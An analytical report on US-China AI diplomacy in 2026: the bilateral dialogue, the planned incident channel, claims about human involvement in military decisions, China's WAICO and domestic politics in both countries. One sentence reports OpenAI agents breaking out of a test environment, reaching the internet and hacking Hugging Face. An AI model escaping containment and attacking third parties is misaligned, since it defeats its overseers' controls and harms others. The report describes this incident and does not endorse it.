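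On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "AI" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* reports that the order binds only the executive branch. Federal law keeps its 2020 definition of AI, and the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a definition of super intelligence. Washington had therefore used the new term in the dialogue's name before defining it.

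Since the 1990s, academics have used "superintelligence" to mean machines that do not yet exist. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect far smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. Under that definition, a channel for "SI incidents" would have no incidents to report today. The White House clearly uses the word to mean all AI, and there is no sign that the disagreement has delayed the work. It could cause minor problems when the two sides have to define an incident in two languages.

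### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the meeting would advance the dialogue, whose purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

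The part about testing went well beyond the September texts, which promised only an exchange of views. A government can share a method for checking whether a model will help someone break into a power grid, without sharing the model itself. Testing before release is particularly useful for open-weight models because nobody can recall them afterwards. If Chinese and American testers used similar methods, each side could also interpret the other's warnings more easily.

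But Bessent was describing what Washington expected, and Beijing doesn't appear to have confirmed it. The closest thing to a Chinese response is what Cai Cuihong wrote in May about exchanges on equal terms, but Cai is an academic and does not speak for the government.

Bessent also said the channel was for "serious" incidents and that each side should be able to send prompt warnings about those involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week after the speech, there had been no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

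The rest of the speech was cautious. Bessent said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences and that their interests would not always coincide. Trump had already said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

### Shenzhen in November

Trump landed in Shenzhen on 18 November, and Xi met him at the airport. They held talks the next day, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an hour-long meeting. In his opening remarks, Trump talked about the Strait of Hormuz, Iran's nuclear programme, the Board of Trade and American farmers.

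China published an account of the meeting the same day. In it, Xi proposes that the two countries strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese readout also says both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI and drug controls, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports. They also promised an action plan, but it is for the relationship as a whole rather than for AI specifically.

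The White House had still not published a readout when that report appeared. Trump's comments on AI in Shenzhen came in his public remarks at the APEC summit. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, but also called it "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" and said that "we have to watch it". Xi asked for coordination on AI safety the same day. The two positions are compatible if coordination means talking and sending warnings, but they would conflict if Beijing wanted to build the results into an international body, as it has long proposed.

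#### Humans in military decisions

Bessent made the most substantial claim about Shenzhen a day later, on 20 November. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, and he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him at some length.

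Bessent described the agreement in ways that differ in scope. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview he said that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under "any military decisions", a ship's gun could not fire at incoming missiles unless a sailor had some part in each shot. The later version would let the gun fire by itself, since firing at a missile does not launch a major operation. It would also let a general order an attack and leave software to choose every target.

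"Involved" is also a weak word, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation after two seconds has been involved. In the 2024 Lima statement, Biden and Xi affirmed "human control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is a higher standard, at least on paper. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on AI recommendations under the pressure of war unless governments clearly define which decisions must stay with humans. China's military may have a reason to keep human review short, since Liao said it has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its opponents.

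The Shenzhen statement covers more than the Lima one because it includes conventional war, which matters for the warning systems and drones that the two militaries might use around Taiwan. But both governments eventually published the Lima wording. The new agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks, VOA reported the following week. After Lima, Beijing added the missing passages a day later, but it has apparently not done so this time.

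China's published wording neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent's account. "AI always remains under human control" is broader than his version, since it covers hospitals and power stations as well as armies, but vaguer, since it doesn't mention any decision that a human must make. Beijing has used nearly the same phrase since at least September, before the presidents had reached any agreement on military decisions, so the phrase doesn't show that Xi accepted a military rule.

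There are still reasons to take Bessent seriously. He sat beside Trump as the meeting opened and gave his account within a day. An invented agreement would have been awkward for Beijing, which seems not to have denied his account. But as treasury secretary, he does not command forces or write military doctrine. Most likely, the presidents said something to this effect and their officials have not yet put it in writing.

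#### "Minimum guardrails"

After the meeting, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) made the stronger claim that the presidents had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety. It did not say who had used the phrase, what the guardrails were or whom they would bind. The phrase appears in neither Global Times' account of the Chinese readout nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview. It may be a loose summary of the point about military decisions, or of Xi's call for coordination. On this evidence, it should not be counted as an agreement.

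According to the same report, Trump said that he and Xi discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but did not go into a definition. They had apparently still not discussed what the word meant two months after the White House announced that they had agreed on it.

### Was there a separate session in November?

The US and China probably did not hold the AI talks expected in November, or at least neither government has made such talks public. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described them as due that month. Accounts of the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen place Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio beside Trump but don't mention a separate group of AI officials.

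China's commerce ministry announced on 19 November that officials had held the Board of Trade's first meeting by video six days earlier, and that the board's working group on agriculture would meet soon. Beijing had also publicly promised an AI exchange for November. Since it announced a video call about tariffs, it would probably have announced an AI session too, though officials could have met quietly or in the last days of the month.

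If there was no separate session, the presidents' own conversation may have been the promised exchange. Bessent's remark that Shenzhen would advance the dialogue supports this reading. But the meeting also covered trade, Taiwan, drugs and online fraud, so the presidents probably had little time to compare ways to test a model. If their conversation was not the exchange, both governments missed the date they had set in September.

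Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The public agenda covers trade. They still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens to the tariff truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view". Neither government seems to have announced an AI item for the meeting. A written version of the military statement would be an obvious candidate if, as Bessent says, both presidents already accept its substance.

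The table sets out where each item stood on 6 December 2026.

| Item | Who announced it | Did both sides confirm it? | What is undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government dialogue on AI | China on 19 May; both governments in September | Yes | Members, agenda, frequency, and whether it will produce anything in writing |
| Date of the next exchange | Both governments in September | Partly: "by November" in Washington's text, "in November" in Beijing's | Whether the Shenzhen meeting counted |
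| Incident channel | Both governments in September | Yes, as something still to be set up | What an incident is, who staffs the line, what a warning contains, and when it opens |
| The name "super intelligence" | The White House in September | No; Beijing still writes "AI" | The term itself, and which technologies are "applicable" |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent on 10 November | No public Chinese confirmation | Which models, which tests and which institutions |
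| Coordination on safety risks, with AI under human control | China on 19 November | No American text; Trump said only that "we have to be careful" | What coordination would consist of |
| Humans in major military decisions | Bessent on 20 November | No; neither side has published a text | "Major", "involved", and which weapons and systems it covers |
| "Minimum guardrails" | BigGo Finance on 19 November | No | What the guardrails are and whom they bind |

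## What does Beijing want, and what limits it at home?

China's government wants AI to spread quickly through the economy but stay under control. It also wants international rules that don't leave China in second place. Chinese leaders say most of this openly. But by "control" they may mean preventing runaway AI, foreign hacking, or political dissent, and Washington doesn't want to help suppress dissent.

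### The official position

The fullest recent statement of Beijing's aims is Xi's *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), delivered at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. He said countries need laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control", and should keep refining their measures to "forestall loss of control". He also urged them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint about American policy. Xi listed openness and innovation ahead of safety and encouraged open-source development.

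In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls Xi's reference to "loss of control" in his speech his first known mention of the risk in connection with AI specifically. In January, he had raised it about future technologies in general. Arcesati is not convinced that he meant what Western safety researchers mean, which is systems that pursue aims their makers never intended. "Controllable" in Chinese policy documents can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, the Communist Party's main theory journal carried an essay that defined human control broadly, to include the preservation of human judgment. However, Xi also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, and an inherent risk could be a flaw in the model itself.

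"Misuse" is just as vague a term, so both governments can promise to prevent it while thinking of different culprits. In September Xi proposed to Trump that they "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to the Chinese readout quoted in Stan (2026), *'Always under human control'*. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had published an essay on the subject. He warned that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's political and ideological security, and that foreign spy agencies were using it to harvest Chinese data, as KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports. Bessent, by contrast, worries about powerful models reaching criminals and terrorists.

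The foreign ministry's reply to Dario Amodei seems aimed at talk of a Chinese threat at least as much as at talk of dangerous AI. On 12 September Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down. His essay warned of "grave danger" from a Chinese lead and asked Washington to keep its chip restrictions. Two days later spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). His Chinese wording, in etnet's *散播人工智能威脅敘事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), was closer to "spreading threat narratives".

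The next day Guo sounded more like Amodei. He said governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards" to prevent AI from getting out of control, and that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). He did not say in either reported answer what China would do if the United States slowed down.

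### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Beijing wants the United Nations to take the main role in governing AI, and developing countries to have a larger say. It has also created an intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. China proposed WAICO in July 2025, at the conference where it released its global AI governance plan. The plan calls AI an "international public good", according to Digital Watch's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In June 2026 the Chinese government invited other countries to join WAICO while presenting a white paper on global governance, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

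Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026. They include Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian states (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). No member of the G7 or the European Union signed (The Business Times, *Waico*, 2026). In November China's legislature ratified the agreement, making China the first of the founding members, by then 38, to do so (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November.

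So far WAICO looks more like a development agency than a safety regulator. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the agreement says AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair". Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) lists its work as exchanging technology, aligning national strategies, conducting joint research and education, and using AI in industry and medicine. At the first WAICO summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, which suggests that the founders had not planned one. Iran's delegates also asked for affordable access to computing power and condemned American and Israeli military use of AI, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

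In July, Xi offered 5,000 training places over five years, AI cooperation centres with six international blocs, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Such practical help may matter more than a debate about superintelligence to a government that can't afford frontier American models. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that WAICO is an attempt to compete with Washington over governance and to get developing countries to use Chinese AI. But Schaefer noted that China had a poor record of founding such bodies, and wanted to see a broader range of members before calling this one a success.

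UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 governance proposals, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Trump told the UN in September that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI, so WAICO can't replace the 2026 dialogue.

### Growth, self-reliance and the American lead

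A slowdown in AI would conflict with China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030. The Party's recommendations for the plan, adopted in October 2025, call for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in semiconductors and other technologies that China still buys abroad. The AI Plus programme, which Xi praised in Shanghai, is meant to put AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. In August 2025, the State Council set targets for AI devices and agents to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Xinhua reports that China's core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025.

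Officials also suspect that safety rules would preserve America's lead. A slowdown that bound China too would "freeze the race" while the United States was ahead, according to an opinion article in The Brussels Times, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026). The article adds that China is building power stations much faster than the United States, so its position may improve with time. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked, in the KPBS report, what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to the computing power that frontier models need.

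The suspicion is stronger for some rules than for others. If both countries halved their pace, a three-month Chinese lag would become a six-month one. If they instead agreed to cap model capability, American laboratories would reach the cap first and Chinese ones would catch up. Warning each other about a runaway agent does not lock in either country's position, which may help explain why Beijing accepted the incident channel while ignoring calls for a slowdown.

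Beijing has softened on AI risk talks before. A former Biden administration official recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that China at first gave proposals for such talks "a cold shoulder" because of export controls. It changed its approach after realising that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that talking had little downside. Restrictions on the laboratories would have much greater downsides for Beijing, and the official's account doesn't suggest that its attitude to restrictions has changed.

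### Preparing for the next president

In private, most Chinese foreign policy specialists expect Trump's successor to return to rivalry with China, according to *China Is Preparing for the End of Detente* (2026) by Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Sun writes that they credit Trump personally for the improvement in relations, while Beijing publicly attributes it to China's economic strength, because each country can now badly damage the other's economy. The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections made the specialists gloomier.

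Beijing wants to get as much as possible out of the next two years. Yun Sun argues that Beijing cares more about how the relationship is described overall than about any agreement between officials, and that practical results are meant to show Americans the benefits of good relations. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) similarly finds that Beijing is focused on its long-term position rather than on breakthroughs with Trump.

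Neither article is mainly about AI, but both suggest how Beijing might approach the dialogue. Beijing has good reason to want a channel that a future president would find awkward to close. It has less reason to tell American officials about weaknesses in Chinese models, because any hostile administration that took office in January 2029 would inherit the information.

### Who speaks for China on AI?

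At the Shanghai conference in July, China's National Development and Reform Commission issued an action plan for international cooperation on AI development, and the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, separately issued an international initiative on governing AI agents. In September, besides the statements from Guo and Chen, the commerce ministry defended distillation as a common industry practice and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly.

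Responsibility for testing is also divided. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, drafts safety frameworks and recently set up a working group on AI safety. A think tank under the industry ministry runs its own tests, and announced in February 2026 that it would add frontier risks to them, according to AI Safety in China. A third body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, handles dealings with foreign safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says well-connected experts created it because they wanted China to join global discussions of frontier risk, and had to make it suit domestic politics. Elmgren (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, says it has leading experts but sees obstacles to its gaining influence.

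Outsiders mostly infer rivalry between these bodies from their publicly documented overlap, since any actual quarrels are not on public record. China's slowness in choosing ministries for the dialogue could be a sign of rivalry or just of ordinary bureaucracy. Either way, American negotiators face the same practical difficulty, which is that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the foreign ministry can make a promise about AI, but the regulators who deal with Chinese laboratories every day work for other bodies.

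### How the state directs private companies

The leading Chinese developers are mostly private companies, and the state has several ways to steer them. The best documented is its control over product launches. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before it offers the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion. In practice, this works as a licence. According to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, developers assess themselves and submit the results to a registry, and regulators worried about biological weapons could ask for a test of that risk in the same self-assessment. The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of the services it has accepted, so outsiders can see much of how the system works.

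The Communist Party also has a presence inside companies. Its constitution calls for a branch, or cell, wherever at least three Party members work, and Chinese company law requires businesses to support the branch's activities. Almost nothing is known about what the cells do inside DeepSeek or Moonshot, and there seems to be no public evidence that one has decided whether to release a model.

#### Travel

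In 2025 the authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, the Wall Street Journal reported. By May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before any trip abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Beijing had long imposed such restrictions on nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies, but not on private staff. It chooses whom to restrict based on their importance to the country as well as their rank.

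*China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) describes new rules that let the authorities stop engineers and founders from leaving China. A few days later, on 28 September, Bloomberg reported that certain AI and chip executives must also get permission for their spouses and children to leave, even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026).

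The evidence for these measures is weaker than for the filing system. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, and the industry ministry did not answer its questions in May. Nobody outside the government knows how many people are on the list. Prior's article is short and appeared in a minor outlet. Still, Bloomberg's two reports, four months apart, describe the same policy growing stricter, and the Manus case fits that pattern.

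#### Foreign deals

The American company Meta paid $2 billion for Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore. Beijing demanded that Meta undo the purchase and barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China while it investigated, the Financial Times reported. Beijing also moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology companies. In October it proposed export controls on AI technology. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China, did not expect the controls to end the release of open-weight models.

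Other founders learned from the Manus case that moving a company abroad does not put it out of Beijing's reach. Bloomberg's report suggests that engineers with global ambitions may respond by leaving China earlier in their careers, which would defeat the purpose of the policy.

#### Speaking abroad

A Chinese founder who needs a regulator's approval to release a product and an official's permission for personal travel has strong reasons not to contradict the government at a conference abroad, even though none of these reports describes a ban on discussing AI safety with foreigners. A Chinese executive's public agreement with Beijing is therefore weak evidence of what the executive thinks.

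It is easier for foreigners to go to China. At Concordia AI's safety forum in Shanghai in July, the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio spoke on the same programme as Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Their subjects included open-weight models and self-improving AI systems, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Neither Zhou nor Xue works for a private developer, though.

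### Chinese experts disagree with one another

Specialists in China publicly debated the terms of cooperation when Trump visited in May, and AI Safety in China collected several of their views. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and instead wants the two countries to compare safety tests, agree on terminology, rehearse AI emergencies and tell each other about incidents. Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao proposes a much longer agenda, covering deepfakes, jobs, climate change, public health and legal questions as well as nuclear weapons and runaway agents.

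Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would limit US-China coordination on AI safety to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks, fraud, critical infrastructure and loss of control. Cai mainly fears that "AI security" will become an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models, scientific exchange and the movement of talent. Cai directs this criticism at Washington, but it would also apply to Beijing's own travel limits.

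They also disagree about who should take part. Cai says global governance must not become a closed club and must include developing countries. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) argues that only China and the United States have the capacity and resources to lead the world towards a workable system. CICIR is a research arm of the Ministry of State Security, according to War on the Rocks, so its essay may be closer to official thinking than an academic's would be. Xi expressed a view like Cai's in his Shanghai speech, but his dialogue with Trump looks more like CICIR's model.

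Experts were interested in frontier risk well before China's leaders showed much public interest. AI Safety in China noted at the time that official readouts from the opening of the World Internet Conference in November 2025 barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. Eight months later, Xi was talking about loss of control. The experts may have persuaded him. Another explanation, which Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gave DigiChina, is that officials thought extreme risks were distant while Chinese models lagged, and took more interest as those models approached the frontier.

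### Is the safety language only a tactic?

Beijing burdens its own companies, which it would have little reason to do if it talked about safety only to impress foreigners or slow down its rival. Chatbots need clearance before launch, and in September Gizmodo reported that the Cyberspace Administration was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Nathan Goes to China* spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and concluded that the common American claim that China doesn't care about AI safety is wrong.

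Most of the binding rules, however, address a different danger from the one Xi discussed with Trump. The 2023 measures require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and the official testing standard deals mainly with illegal content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing. The measures apply only to services for the public inside China, so a laboratory does not need clearance under them to publish a model's weights for download abroad. The Claude investigation also addressed a different danger, that of data leaving the country. The rules confirm that the Party takes control of information seriously.

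Loss of control and biological weapons appear mostly in non-binding documents. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published on 14 September 2026, revises the official list of risks and recommends safeguards. The government announced plans for a national AI law in June 2023. Experts have since drafted versions with provisions on frontier safety, and Concordia AI was still reporting on expert drafts in October 2026. Lu calls China's requirements for the underlying models modest.

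The new framework probably came out when it did because of an annual routine, not because Xi was due to meet Trump ten days later. TC260 published version 2.0 in September 2025, when the two governments had no AI talks planned. The new tests in February show that Chinese officials were also working on frontier risks in months with no summit.

Beijing's safety language therefore appears to be more than a tactic, although it is certainly useful to Beijing. Lu points out that sharing foreign concerns about safety helps China win markets and a claim to leadership. Schaefer expects more testing of capabilities before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. But Beijing has not yet shown that it will hold back a profitable model on safety grounds. A binding requirement to test open-weight models for cyber and biological risks, with the power to stop a release, would be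 much better evidence of this than more speeches.

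## What does Washington want, and what limits it at home?

Trump wants American companies to keep their lead in AI and opposes any rule that might make them lose it. Within those limits, he has let Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent talk to Beijing about shared dangers. Congress may soon give the government more power over AI companies, but members of both parties oppose the chip concessions that China wants most.

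### Trump's position from September to November

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked another company, Hugging Face. After the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in early September, reporters began asking Trump about AI. "It's going to be fine," he told one of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'It's going to be fine'* (2026). He said his only concern was that the United States might not win.

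On 13 September, Trump said that "we can put guardrails" on AI but complained that "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger, according to KIOS's *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (2026). The next day he wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, as the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) reports. He also claimed Xi had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI", according to NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy*. This claim is hard to reconcile with Xi's call in July for safeguards against loss of control.

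Ten days later, in the post about leaving AI "exactly where it is", Trump also wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

Trump's tone softened after his party's defeat in the November midterm elections, but his position changed less. "I don't mind guardrails," he said in a CBS interview broadcast on 8 November, as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* presents this as a sign of openness, but he had said much the same in Ireland, one day before the "hoax" posts. Eleven days after the broadcast, in Shenzhen, he rejected "globalist regulation" and "anything to control or stifle SI", according to Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump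 tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

In the same interview, Trump said that China had no guardrails. He was wrong about chatbots offered to the Chinese public, but closer to the truth about the risks of loss of control and biological weapons.

Trump's administration has restrained AI companies when it wanted to. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Trump told CBS that the Justice Department had warned someone at the top of a big AI company to "get ready to go to jail", according to the Freedom Bunker blog post *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026). He wouldn't name the person. So he opposes restraint itself less than permanent rules he does not control. This limits what he can offer Xi, because a promise that depends on one president pressuring companies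 may not outlast his term.

Trump's formal policy is voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a June executive order asked developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to their most capable models, down from 90 days in a draft, and ruled out compulsory licensing. On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page White House accord that Trump described as "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They promised to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or standard test.

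On 3 December, US officials met the accord's six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic). The companies agreed to have the internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Bessent's case for talking

Bessent is as convinced as Trump that the US is in an AI race with China. On 8 September he told an audience in Washington, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. But he treats the American lead as a reason to negotiate. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that in May he said the two countries could discuss AI "because we are in the lead".

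The treasury secretary became involved through the banks. Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and the Treasury was helping the 11 largest American banks fix their software, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. Criminals with a similar model could attack the financial system from anywhere, so he had a practical reason to care who could get one. The June order then directed his department to set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute the repairs.

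The incident channel seems to have been an American idea. According to the Los Angeles Times, Bessent said on 21 September that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" and wanted a shared view of "common goals, and common threats". US officials told the newspaper that his New York meeting with the Chinese was mainly about AI, although the Chinese account had one sentence on the subject. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts these talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails that week.

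If Washington's influence comes from its lead in AI, as Bessent argues, that influence could shrink quickly, because the best Chinese model trails the public American ones by only about three months. Bessent also said in May that the administration would put "US best practices, US values" into its approach and then "roll those out to the world". Beijing is unlikely to accept that, judging by Cai Cuihong's objection to American-defined frameworks.

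Few others in the administration share Bessent's concern about AI. A senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times that he and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most worried and that "most of the administration is accelerationist", meaning that it wants the technology to advance as fast as possible. The source is anonymous and has its own interests, but other evidence is consistent with the claim. During the September argument, the Defense Department posted a graphic promoting "AI-First" and "Americanism, not effective altruism", a philanthropic movement that takes AI risk seriously. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down if they were frightened but to "stop pretending" that they needed anyone's permission.

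### Treasury and Commerce

Bessent runs the talks, but the Commerce Department controls much of what they cover, including which AI chips American companies may sell to China. When reporters asked Bessent during the May summit about the clearance of about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, he told CNBC that he did not know about it and that Commerce made such decisions. The testing centre CAISI is also part of Commerce. If the United States and China do exchange testing methods, as Bessent said he expected, Commerce staff, who do not report to him, will have to do most of the work.

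Beijing wants to discuss chips in the same conversation as safety, but Bessent, who leads that conversation for the United States, says he can't make decisions about chips. This doesn't prove that the departments are quarrelling, since he may have been avoiding an awkward question.

### Hawks and the Huang affair

Many people in Washington want the dialogue to achieve little. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026), written for the Heritage Foundation, a think tank close to many Republicans, gives the conservative version of this view. Harding approves of the May summit because it calmed the relationship without American concessions, and recommends that the government reject Chinese trade and investment proposals unless any security risk is clearly manageable. AI is one of the fields Harding lists as sensitive. Harding also mentions that the American delegation had orders to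 throw away everything it received in China, probably for fear of espionage.

Democrats can be just as tough on technology. House Democrats Ami Bera and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced a bill that would require Congress to approve exports of advanced AI chips to China, according to Capitol Releases. A Senate bill from Democrat Jeanne Shaheen and Republican Pete Ricketts would create a $500 million fund to help allied governments buy American technology instead of Chinese, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers seek to undercut Chinese AI and tech sales abroad*. The Senate bill wouldn't prevent a safety agreement, but it would set Washington against Beijing's effort to supply developing countries with AI.

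A scandal in November helped the hawks. The New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. According to The Straits Times, China's foreign ministry called the accusation "a smear", and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets had been compromised. Huang resigned, but the board reinstated him on 23 November, saying after input from the government that his return posed no security risk. NPR reported that Trump claimed the credit.

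Huang then faced hearings in both chambers of Congress. He said he had not known that the woman might be an intelligence asset or that her company was diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The Republican Brian Mast accused him of "very willful blindness", and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren said he had lied to Congress about counting the chips. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek.

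The affair has not visibly disturbed the AI dialogue. Bessent left it out of his speech on 10 November, and the Shenzhen summit went ahead. But the affair has probably made it politically harder for Trump to ease chip controls, because every sale to China now raises questions about Nvidia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, around the time of the Miami summit. Scientists who want to work with Chinese colleagues may also face more suspicion, though there is no public evidence of this so far.

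### What the midterms changed

Republicans lost both the House and the Senate. From January, Democrats will have new powers over budgets, hearings and subpoenas, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). They will also decide which bills come to a vote. In September, it was far from clear whether Speaker Mike Johnson would let a strong AI bill reach the House floor. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he said. Trump can still veto whatever the new Congress passes.

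Several leading Democrats want both regulation and talks with China. Hillary Clinton said before Xi's visit that the government should "come up with a plan to enlist the Chinese". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, called on Trump and Xi to negotiate a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a 'Hoax'*. But the new majority will press the administration harder on chips. It could easily support Bessent's dialogue while ruling out the trade that would interest Beijing most.

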